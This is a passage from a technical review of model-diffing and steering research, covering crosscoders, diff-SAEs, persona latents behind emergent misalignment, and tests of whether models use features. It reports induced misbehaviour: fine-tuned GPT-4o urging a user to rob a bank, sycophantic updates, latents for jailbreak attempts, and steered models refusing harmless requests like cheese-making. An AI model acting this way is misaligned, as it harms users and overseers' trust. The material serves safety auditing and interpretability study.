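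In all three designs, exclusive concepts were learned later in training than shared ones. The competition for dictionary space that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described explains the delay. A latent for a shared concept helps reconstruct both models' activations, so training pushes latents about twice as hard towards shared concepts as towards exclusive ones. The shared concepts are learned first, and a small dictionary may have few latents left for the exclusive ones. The DFC shortens the delay because latents in A's block are not trained to reconstruct model B's activations.

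But a latent in A's block can still learn a shared concept, and training rewards this as much as learning an equally common and equally strong exclusive one. If the shared block has no room for a shared concept, a latent in A's block can learn A's version and a latent in B's block can learn B's version. This is latent decoupling again, except that here the researcher has set the zeros. The researcher also fixes the size of the exclusive blocks in advance, so the number of exclusive latents in a DFC can't be used to estimate how much two models differ. If a block has more latents than there are exclusive concepts, the extra ones learn something else or stop firing.

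### When only the use of a concept changes

In this synthetic setting, a shared concept is always active in both models at once and with the same strength. The models can differ in which concepts they have but not in when they use them, so the setting doesn't cover changes like the one in the distilled student, which used its "Wait" latent less often after distillation than before.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had tried the opposite arrangement. In their first toy model, with a fixed set of shared and exclusive concepts, the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the true proportions. In a variant, they drew all concepts from a common pool and gave each a probability of being active in both models together, from 0 (active in each model independently) to 1 (always active in both at once). Although both models had every concept, the crosscoder represented the low-probability ones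 with matching exclusive latents.

The same thing can happen with real models after a tiny change. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B to predict the last word of 2,000 passages, half ending in "blue" and half in "green". One copy learned the true endings. The other was trained with the colours swapped in half of the passages, which ties blue and green more closely together but teaches the model no new colour. A standard crosscoder trained on the two copies learned a blue-and-green latent marked as exclusive to each copy, and the two latents' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

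A twin like that at least lets a researcher see that something is off. When the researchers compared the swapped copy with the original Gemma, the swapped copy again had an exclusive blue-and-green latent, but the original had no exclusive twin. The warning sign was instead a shared latent with a similarity of 0.91, which someone reading only the exclusive list would miss. The experiment used a lenient cut-off (a relative decoder norm of 0.7), so a stricter one might have removed some of these latents.

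Jiralerspong and Bricken mention finding matching latents of this kind in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. The good recall they report on invented activations is therefore weak evidence of how well a DFC would do on a model before and after fine-tuning, where changes in use are probably common.

### Llama against Qwen, without an answer key

Jiralerspong and Bricken next compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. The two models split text into tokens differently, so a word that is one token for one model may be several for the other. The researchers therefore matched stretches of text and took each model's activation at the last token of each stretch. This worked for 99.2 per cent of a sample of 1,000 texts. They used a DFC with 131,072 latents, 5 per cent of them reserved for each model, and trained it on 100 million matched pairs, half from web pages and half from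 chats.

They first checked that the shared block aligns the two models. They took directions for sycophancy, evil and hallucination that another method had found in Llama. To translate each one to Qwen, they took a weighted average of the Qwen directions for the ten shared latents closest to it. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced much the same behaviour as steering Llama with the original. None of the three original directions was close to any single latent (the highest similarity was 0.38), so the dictionary had not just memorised them.

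For the exclusive blocks they invented an exclusivity score. It works as follows:

1. Train an affine map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Pass the latent's direction d through the map to get d′ = W d + b.
3. Steer the first model with d and the second with d′, at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate from 1 to 5 how similar the two effects are, and subtract the rating from 6.

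A score of 5 means the effect did not carry over at all, and a score of 1 means it carried over almost perfectly. The researchers sampled 500 latents from each group and kept only those that still fired, had a clear description and a recognisable effect in their own model. They checked 25 of the judge's ratings by hand.

The scores of the DFC's exclusive latents were heavily concentrated at 5. The standard crosscoder's comparison set was the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model. Their scores formed two clumps, one at 5 and a sizeable one near 1. Shared latents from the two crosscoders had almost identical score distributions. Both crosscoders used the same map and judge, so this is decent evidence that the DFC's exclusive blocks contain fewer latents that plainly work in both models.

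The test is much weaker evidence that the latents scoring 5 are truly exclusive. One of them, from Llama, represents floating islands. Steering Llama with it produced text about floating islands, restaurants and birds. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" and then break down into punctuation. The judge's instructions were to ignore incoherence and compare only the topics, so the latent scored as highly exclusive. Qwen can presumably write about floating islands if asked, so the test showed only that this particular vector made Qwen's output incoherent.

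A poor map is an obvious possible explanation. Both models' activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a linear map is fully determined by where it sends 4,096 independent directions and can't fit each of the dictionary's 131,072 latents separately. Training minimises the average squared error over ordinary text, so the map will fit common concepts but may translate rare ones badly. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens adds almost nothing to that average, even if its translation is completely wrong. The formula also includes a constant b, which belongs in a map between activations but not in a map between steering directions. Steering adds a displacement d, which such a map turns into W d alone. Adding b shifts every translated direction by the same vector, which could spoil the transfer if b is long compared with W d.

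The score is therefore lopsided. If a latent transfers successfully, the other model can clearly respond to the same thing, and the label "exclusive" is in trouble. If the transfer fails, the concept may be missing, or the other model may spread it over several directions, or the map may be bad at it. Jiralerspong and Bricken list the quality of the map among the score's limitations. A random sample of the latents with a perfect 5 suggests that the problem is a large one:

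| Scored 5 as exclusive to Llama | Scored 5 as exclusive to Qwen |
|---|---|
| Hiking trails and outdoor paths | Leap years and calendar systems |
| Severe winter weather | Installing software on Linux |
| Transport advice for tourists | The phrase "building materials" |
| Changes of state, usually with "into" | The Django web framework |

Llama almost certainly has some representation of Django, and Qwen almost certainly has one of bad winter weather. The researchers use "exclusive" to mean that one model has a distinct direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other, and they don't infer that the other model lacks the concept. That definition is reasonable, but directions in two models that different companies trained separately can meet it fairly easily.

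### The political latents

The best-known results from the comparison have additional support because the two models already behave differently on those subjects. Qwen declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the DFC put a latent for Chinese political repression and dissent in Qwen's block. Suppressing this latent made Qwen discuss the events of 1989, and amplifying it made Qwen defend the government. Llama's block had a latent for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it made Llama assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

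The translated versions of these latents had almost no effect in the other model across 30 prompts each. Qwen's rating for American exceptionalism stayed at 20 per cent, the lowest on the scale. Errors in the map could again explain this, and steering is itself limited evidence. Still, the researchers found no latent for Chinese government positions in Llama's block and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's.

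Both blocks contain latents for hacking instructions, explicit sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to get round a model's safety training, although Llama and Qwen refuse such requests in similar ways. The researchers suggest that the models may implement the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Decoupling would also produce pairs of similar latents, one in each block, and the researchers count these pairs as possible false positives.

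The researchers had expected the Chinese latent because of earlier research on censorship in Chinese models. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, found an unexpected latent in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they suppressed it, the model tried to provide song lyrics it normally refuses to give, but mostly made them up. When they amplified it, the model refused to share a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. The DeepSeek model does not refuse such requests, so here too a difference in behaviour supports the label.

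### Should an auditor prefer recall?

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the DFC's extra false positives are acceptable because missing a dangerous difference is worse for a safety auditor than following up a spurious one. Anthropic likewise describes the method as a "high-recall screening tool". The argument is sound if checking a candidate takes little work and the checks don't reject the real differences the screening found.

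The share of a method's finds that are false depends on how rare the true differences are. If a method finds every exclusive concept but also mislabels 2 per cent of the shared ones, it would report 102 true finds and about 39 false ones in the invented world, which is a good list. If only 2 of the 2,048 concepts were exclusive, as might happen after a narrow fine-tuning, the same error rate would give 2 true finds and about 41 false ones.

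The comparison of Llama and Qwen produced far longer lists:

| | Qwen's block | Llama's block |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still firing | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Still firing, with a clear description | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged by Claude as worth a look | 251 | 351 |
| Presented as clear differences that respond to steering | 4 | 1 |

More than 9,000 latents were too many to read, so the researchers had Claude flag those whose descriptions suggested harmful or otherwise concerning content. This filter discarded over 93 per cent of the latents. It limits the recall of the whole procedure, however good the crosscoder's recall is, and it selects only for harms that resemble known ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken open their paper with the flattering GPT-4o update as a change that diffing might have caught. Yet their instructions to Claude give idioms that express positive sentiment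 as an example of a harmless latent, so the filter could easily have discarded a latent for gushing praise.

The crosscoder's recall is also less reliable on real models than on invented ones. Anthropic reports that the Chinese latent appeared in all five runs and American exceptionalism in four. But the runs used three different block sizes, and only three of them used the 5 per cent setting with different random seeds. Anthropic lists ten kinds of political latent across those three runs, of which the first found nine, the second three and the third four. Some of the missing ones may have merged into broader latents, since the third run's main Chinese latent also covered Taiwan. Still, an auditor who had done only the second run would have missed American exceptionalism.

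In its single run, the standard crosscoder found a broad latent for authoritarian governments and another for American political rhetoric, which ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that a shortlist of 1,310, the size of their smallest exclusive block, would have missed both. A shortlist as long as the 5 per cent block would have included them, so part of the DFC's advantage here comes from giving the auditor a longer list. Even at that length, though, the standard crosscoder had nothing as specific as the DFC's separate latents for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad.

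## Do exclusive latents carry the difference in behaviour?

A latent can belong to only one of two models and still have little effect on that model's output. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether the chat-exclusive latents they found in Gemma 2 2B account for the chat model's behaviour. They patched the latents' contributions into the base model's activation and ran the rest of the chat model on the result.

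### The output gap

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such set of probabilities, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t P(t) log (P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t, and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. If the patched model gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A better patch that gives "Sorry" 0.8 and "Sure" 0.2 reduces the divergence by 91 per cent, to about 0.04.

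For a chosen set S of latents, the patched activation is

a_S = a_base + Σ_{j in S} f_j d_j^chat

P is the chat model's output with a_S in place of its own activation, and Q is its true output. If S is empty, the chat model's upper layers receive the unmodified base activation, and the resulting divergence between P and Q is the gap to be closed.

This gap is smaller than the full difference between the two models. The layers above the patch belong to the chat model in every run, so the test doesn't measure what fine-tuning changed in them. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* gives an idea of what that leaves out by replacing the base model's layers with chat layers a few at a time. With half of them replaced, the model already followed instructions. But when asked who had trained it, the model answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI" early in the replacement, and named Google only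 after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25 of 26.

### Which latents close the gap

Minder and colleagues ran the test on 512 chats, with user requests from a public dataset and replies from the chat model. They left out the first token of each reply and averaged the divergence separately over the next nine tokens and over the whole reply. The average was more than three times as high for the nine tokens as for the whole reply, in line with earlier evidence that base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer.

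Patching in everything the dictionary captured closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole replies and 78 per cent on the first nine tokens. In this run, the patch also subtracted the latents' base contributions, so it added only the difference between the two reconstructions. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well. The L1 dictionary therefore holds about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, and its problem is which latents it labels exclusive.

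To test the labels, the researchers took the 3,176 chat-exclusive latents of the L1 crosscoder and the 3,176 latents with the highest norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder, and split each group in half by norm score. Under BatchTopK, the top half, about 2 per cent of the dictionary, closed 50 per cent of the gap on the first nine tokens, while the bottom half closed 6 per cent. Under L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched its BatchTopK counterpart on the early tokens.

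The patching formula may explain why mislabelled latents do so badly. Suppose the chat model's activation along a latent's direction is 1 and the base model's is ν. The base activation starts 1 − ν too low, and the patch adds the full chat contribution of 1, which leaves it ν too high. The patch therefore brings the activation closer to the chat model's only if ν is below 0.5, but two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents have a ratio above 0.6.

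By the same arithmetic, a concept that both models have but the chat model uses more strongly could matter a great deal for behaviour and still do badly in this test, because the patch adds it a second time. This double counting may also explain some of the bottom half's poor result with BatchTopK, since only 134 of those 3,176 latents had a norm score of 0.9 or more.

Single latents can also have recognisable effects. Steering separately with two of the refusal latents made the model decline to explain how to make cheese, on grounds of safety with one latent and harmful stereotypes with the other.

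### What the dictionary misses

Minder and colleagues also patched in only the part of the difference between the two models' activations that the crosscoders fail to reconstruct. This closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction had over whole replies, but much less of it over the first nine tokens. So the crosscoders capture most of how the chat model begins an answer, but the part they miss matters at least as much as the part they capture for how the answer continues.

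The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the divergence does not fall in proportion to the distance covered. For small differences, the divergence is roughly quadratic in the remaining distance, so a patch that moves the activation halfway to the chat model's leaves about a quarter of the divergence and closes about three quarters of the gap. A patch that closes 59 per cent of the gap could therefore cover much less than 59 per cent of the distance.

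This is a serious problem for any claim that a list of latents covers the whole difference between two models. An auditor who read every entry in the dictionary, including the shared ones, would still have no description of the part of the difference that the dictionary misses.

Much of the chat model's behaviour also depends on a few positions in the text. Chat models use special template tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and 40 per cent of the chat-exclusive latents fire mainly on these. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's full activation on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.239 over whole replies and 0.507 on the first nine tokens. This matched or slightly improved on the result of patching in the more chat-specific half of the latents on every token. Changing only the template tokens can affect the whole reply because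 attention in the upper layers lets later tokens draw on information stored at earlier positions.

The template result shows where the difference is but not what it consists of, because the patch replaces the entire activation at those positions, including whatever the dictionary misses. The result also means that an auditor's choice of text matters. The open replication on Gemma trained its crosscoder without the chat template, and Minder and colleagues suggest this and its smaller dictionary as reasons why it found fewer exclusive latents.

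### The diff-SAE on the same test

Dumas, Minder and Nanda repeated the test with a diff-SAE and with an ordinary SAE for the chat model. The table gives the share of the gap that each dictionary closed. The last column is for a much smaller diff-SAE, with 2,304 latents, which they trained to check that the result did not depend on having more latents to choose from.

| What the patch adds | Crosscoder | diff-SAE | Small diff-SAE |
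|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with a scaling ratio below 0.3 | 10–20% | over 40% | 37% |
| Latents with a scaling ratio below 0.6 | 10–20% | about 60% | 55% |
| Full reconstruction | 60% | 88% | 82% |
| Only what the dictionary misses | 60% | 30% | – |

The chat SAE also stayed at around 10 to 20 per cent with its chat-specific latents. The diff-SAE has an advantage in this test because the test patches in activation differences, and the diff-SAE uses all its active latents to represent them. A crosscoder with the same number of active latents has to use most of them for what the two models share. An auditor looking for changes in behaviour still has good reason to want the diff-SAE's advantage.

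The diff-SAE performed this well even though it explained only 82 per cent of the variance in its input, compared with 91 per cent for the chat SAE. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the two dictionaries have different inputs. The researchers suspect that some of the difference between the models' activations is noise with no effect on behaviour, and that the diff-SAE leaves it out. If so, reconstruction error is a poor measure of how useful a diffing dictionary is.

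### A latent that suppresses words

The passages on which a latent fires are a poor guide to its meaning if its main effect is to make some word less likely. In a two-week project on the same two Gemma models, researchers trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents and instead examined how the latents affect the output. They picked a token where the models' predictions differed greatly, added a small multiple λ of each latent's direction to the base activation, and calculated how fast the KL divergence changed with λ. For a small step of a given size, the latent with the most negative slope brings the base model's prediction closest to the chat model's.

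In one example, the chat model's reply continued with "you", leading to a refusal, while the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99 at the same position. Steering the base model with the top latent raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the divergence.

The researchers then started from a given latent and listed the tokens where its slope was among the three most negative, along with the words to which the chat model gave a higher or lower probability than the base model did. They called this list a KL dashboard. On one latent's dashboard, "concerns" was the most suppressed word in three of the contexts.

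To test this, the researchers built a hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. They gave it a greeting that broke off after an offer to help with any questions. Of 1,000 continuations, 42 per cent began with "or concerns". When they steered with the latent, only 2 per cent did, and "you have" became the most common continuation. This is one latent in one context, but it is a clear example of a change that makes a model say something less often.

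### Steering towards and away from misalignment

KL divergence measures every change in the output, including those irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. To explain one particular change, researchers need a direct measure of that behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field. These models showed emergent misalignment. For example, one fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

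The misalignment score is the percentage of answers to 44 test prompts that a grading model labelled malicious or unethical. The original GPT-4o scored 0. Models fine-tuned on bad advice about maths, science, health or cars scored between 56 and 71 per cent, and the model fine-tuned on insecure code scored 20 per cent.

Wang and colleagues did not use a crosscoder. They trained one SAE, with 2.1 million latents, on the base model underlying GPT-4o and applied it to the chat model before and after the bad fine-tuning. A fixed dictionary has no exclusive latents, so the two models can differ only in how strongly each latent fires. The search had four steps:

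1. Average each latent's activation over the test prompts in both models, and rank the latents by how much fine-tuning increased it.
2. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical length of an activation.
3. Take the 40 that caused the most misalignment, try 15 strengths for each, and keep the highest one that leaves no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.
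4. Select the ten strongest latents, and steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction with them.

The five strongest were:

| Latent | Rank by increase on the test prompts | Rank by increase on the fine-tuning data | Misalignment of GPT-4o when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | 23% |
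| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 | 15% |

The toxic persona latent activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters and on user prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new personality. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o about as misaligned as the models fine-tuned on bad advice. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but was less effective in the model fine-tuned on bad legal advice. Steered answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off abruptly.

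Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain why fine-tuning would activate this latent. They steered the original GPT-4o with it and measured how well the model predicted the fine-tuning data. Its predictions improved on every bad-advice dataset and got worse on almost every good-advice one. Increasing the latent's activation therefore reduces the training loss on bad advice, even if nothing else in the model changes.

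This suggests that the main cause of the new behaviour was already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the same argument with a stricter design. The researchers extract the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compare their interventions with matched random controls.

But the toxic persona latent does not account for everything that fine-tuning changed. On a separate test of factual accuracy, the models fine-tuned on bad advice in those four fields gave wrong answers between 61 and 92 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o steered with the toxic persona latent gave none. Steering with this latent reproduces the general malice but not the wrong answers that the training data contained. Each of the other latents produced its own mix of bad behaviour, and no single latent matched the full profile of any fine-tuned model.

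Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grading model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. The ranking in step 1 doesn't need the test prompts, since the top four latents are still among the first 100 when the ranking uses only the fine-tuning data. But the steering steps only work if someone knows which behaviour to measure. Dumas, Minder and Nanda tried a similar search on Gemma's base and chat models with a base-model SAE, but the latents they found were not interpretable. They list the lack of a steering filter and the much larger difference between the two models as possible reasons.

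### Large changes and causes

None of the nine latents that rank above the toxic persona latent is among the ten strongest, so a large increase in activation is a weak sign that a latent causes the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, try to rank latents by cause directly. They sample good and bad answers to the same prompts from a single misaligned model and give each latent direction d a score at each token of the prompt:

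δ = −(g · d) ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer, the direction in which a small step reduces the answer's probability fastest. The score is high if the latent was unusually active and its activity made the answer more likely. The researchers subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one and average the difference over prompts.

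They then compared the top 100 latents on this measure with the top 100 by change in activation. The first list contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the ranking by activation to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

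Searches for what fine-tuning added can also miss causes that it weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the other end of Wang and colleagues' ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The latent with the largest fall fires most strongly on the template token just before the assistant's reply. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1 per cent. No other latent in this group had this effect.

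But many of the latents that best restored good behaviour caused only limited misalignment when the researchers suppressed them in the original model. A search that only tested whether latents could induce the bad behaviour would have discarded most of them. OpenAI interprets them as protecting against misalignment, and the misaligned persona latents as actively causing it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the ranking and steering on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their comparison controls better for subject matter, because they compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. Fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 per cent. From the 200 latents with the largest increases in each field, they chose candidates whose descriptions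 suggested a link to misbehaviour. Steering with about a fifth of all the candidates induced misalignment.

For three of the models, they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same lists:

| Model | Average misalignment, chosen latents | Average misalignment, random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

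The random latents had also become more active after fine-tuning, so increased activation alone explains very little. Within the lists, a latent's rank did not correlate with its steering effect. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, raised misalignment to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning.

Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed misalignment well for some latents. One latent in Gemma 2 brought the rate of misalignment close to 1 per cent in all three fields that Vetter and colleagues tested. But steering against the latents that induced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a latent induces misalignment through the same mechanism that causes it in the fine-tuned model.

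## When does steering fail to show that the model uses a feature?

Steering with a latent can produce a behaviour even when that latent isn't the reason the fine-tuned model behaves that way. This seems to be true of the strongest misalignment latents in Qwen and Gemma 2. Steering shows that the layers after the edit respond to a direction, but not that the model's own activations ever go as far along it as steering moves them.

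Ablation comes closer to showing that the model uses a latent, because it tests whether the behaviour depends on that latent. Setting the latent to a value it takes on ordinary text tests whether its ordinary variation affects the behaviour. None of these edits can show that fine-tuning created the latent. They all act on a finished model, and editing a direction from earlier training could have the same effects as editing a new one.

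### Two latents for known and unknown names

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) separates four claims about a feature: that it tracks a concept (association), that editing it changes a behaviour (control), that its natural values are enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and that the model's own computation depends on it (use). Someone who says that a latent "causes" a behaviour could mean control, sufficiency or use.

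Their main test case comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then picked the SAE latent that fired most selectively on known entities of all four types, and another for unknown entities. Steering the chat model with the unknown-entity latent made it decline nearly every question about unknown entities, with ten random latents as a comparison. Steering with the known-entity latent made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

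Che and Li first confirmed the association on 800 entities. They measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a latent correctly ranks a random known entity against a random unknown one. The known-entity latent scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent scored 0.745, compared with 0.5 for chance.

Steering with the unknown-entity latent also controlled abstention, raising it from 33.0 to 79.0 per cent on 400 questions about unknown entities. A response counts as abstention if it gives no real answer, such as "I don't know". The added vector was about twice as long as a typical activation.

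Che and Li then set the latent to fixed values on 400 new questions, editing only the last token of the entity's name:

| Latent's value at that token | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Untouched (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the level that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural-range edit raised abstention by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2), so it had little or no effect. The larger edit raised it by 12 points.

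The published steering added 46 points at the same activation level, but it also edited every later token of the prompt. Much of its effect must therefore come from those tokens, which the natural-range test did not edit. Che and Li suggest that large edits may engage computations that ordinary variation never does. The table is also consistent with abstention rising in proportion to the size of the edit. The natural edit raised the latent by about 11 units and the large one by about 112, so a proportional effect would add about 1.1 points for the natural edit, close to what they measured. Under either explanation, the 79 per cent figure is very weak evidence of how much the latent matters in normal use.

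The known-entity latent failed a different test. Gemma answers questions about a video game more accurately under its common name, *Battlefield Play4Free*, than under the rarer abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs of names, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

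Che and Li included a positive control to check that their test could detect an effect. They fitted a refusal direction from pairs of prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. At a single token, they then set the activation's position along this direction to its average for refusals, which raised refusal by 29 points on 100 new prompts. Edits within the natural range can therefore change behaviour, though this direction had an advantage over a single latent because it was fitted to the difference between answering and refusing.

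### Swapping values between prompts

A stricter test pairs a question about a known entity with a similar one about an unknown entity. Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity prompt into the known-entity prompt, and removal does the reverse. Che and Li ran both on the published latents and on a direction that they obtained by subtracting average activations for known entities from those for unknown ones. The table gives the abstention rates:

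| Feature | Known entity, untouched | Known entity, after installation | Unknown entity, after removal | Unknown entity, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 30% | 34% | 56% | 58% |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 30% | 32% | 53% | 58% |
| Average difference, Gemma | 30% | 38% | 41% | 58% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

Neither latent accounts for much of the 28-point gap in Gemma, though the estimates are rough because there were only 148 pairs. For installing the unknown-entity latent, the interval runs from slightly below zero to about a third of the gap.

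Adding the Llama direction is almost enough to produce abstention, but removing it has little effect. Redundancy would explain this, because if either of two signals is enough, adding one produces abstention and removing one changes nothing. The Gemma direction shows the opposite pattern, which would be expected if abstention required several signals together.

Che and Li also edited an earlier layer, then restored the feature's natural value at a later layer to measure how much of the lost behaviour returned. In Llama, the early edit lowered abstention by 12.5 points, and restoring the feature recovered 3.25 of them. A set of 147 latents for singular and plural subjects in Pythia-70m did far better. Installing and removing them each accounted for about 95 per cent of the natural difference, and restoring them reversed 88 per cent of the early edit's effect. So some SAE latents pass all these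 tests, at least as a group and for simple grammar.

### What carries over to diffing

Ferrando and colleagues took both entity latents from an SAE trained on the base model alone, not from a diff. Che and Li's percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often latents from a diff would fail. They also cover only two latents in one small model.

Steering a latent can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally use that latent, and this applies to latents found by model diffing too. Kassem and colleagues check the three highest-scoring non-shared latents in each of their test models by steering and ablation. If only the steering worked, they would have shown that the latents can control the model's behavior, but not that the model uses them.

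Ferrando and colleagues also found that latents from the base model's SAE steered the chat model, and took this to suggest that chat training had "repurposed this existing mechanism". The steering is evidence that the mechanism existed before chat training, since the SAE was trained only on the base model. But chat training repurposed the mechanism only if the chat model relies on these latents when it abstains without steering, and the swaps found little sign of that at the entity token.

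If a latent is correctly labelled as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, its natural value in the base model is about zero everywhere, so any steering of the base model with it goes outside that model's natural range. It makes more sense to judge the steering strength against the latent's range in the fine-tuned model. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary across several language models, offers a workable way to make comparisons between models by expressing steering strength as a multiple of the latent's strong natural activation, defined as the median of its 20 highest values in the model concerned.

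Diffing supplies better pairs because the same prompt can go through both the base and the fine-tuned model, whereas questions about known and unknown entities differ in many ways besides familiarity. The output-gap test on Gemma already uses such pairs to set whole groups of latents to values they take naturally.

### Edits that leave the usual range

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, so adding a vector to one of them practically never lands on another. This is a good reason not to assume that users could obtain a steered behaviour by prompting. But the same argument applies to tiny edits, and presumably to edits within the natural range, so it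 can't distinguish informative from misleading steering. For that, the size of the edit matters more than whether the result exactly matches an activation that a prompt can produce.

The most effective edits often overshoot the change that training made. *MoRFI* (2026) steered fine-tuned models to undo a shift in their latents. The best settings pushed the latents well past their original levels, lowering those that had risen and raising those that had fallen. The steered models improved, but their activations matched neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one. In Gemma 3, Vetter and colleagues found that steering produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so the steering was not a faithful copy of the fine-tuning.

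Even a value copied from a real prompt can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how patching along one direction can activate a pathway that is normally idle. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts but has no effect on the output. The second would change the output but stays at zero on both prompts:

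prompt A = (1, 0), prompt B = (−1, 0), v = (1, 1)/√2

Patching A's value along v into B adds (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The idle coordinate is now 1, so the output changes as if v had carried the information. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the hidden units of a layer's feed-forward block and argue that the residual stream is less prone to them. Model diffing mostly works on the residual stream, so it may be less affected.

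Successful steering also does not identify a unique direction. If J is the matrix that maps a small edit to a change in the output, and Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, report that adding random perpendicular directions made little difference for five traits in two models. Their most striking pair, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 and nearly the same effect, is less persuasive because two vectors that both did very little would also have nearly the same effect.

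### Compensation after an edit

Ablating a latent may have little effect even if the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that normally idle components can take over when an experimenter removes another. The information may also be present at several tokens and layers, so ablating it in one place may not be enough. In Che and Li's control experiment, removing the refusal direction lowered refusal by 6 points when done at one token and by 45 points when done at every layer and token.

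This helps to reconcile their results with another experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, in which abstention fell sharply after they edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. The model may well depend on that direction across many tokens, even though its value at one token barely matters. But directions overlap in superposition, so this broad edit also removes parts of other concepts, which makes the drop weaker evidence about the latent itself.

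Models can also resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8 per cent of answers, the model stopped partway, started again and gave a better answer while the steering continued. The rate was below 1 per cent in four smaller models.

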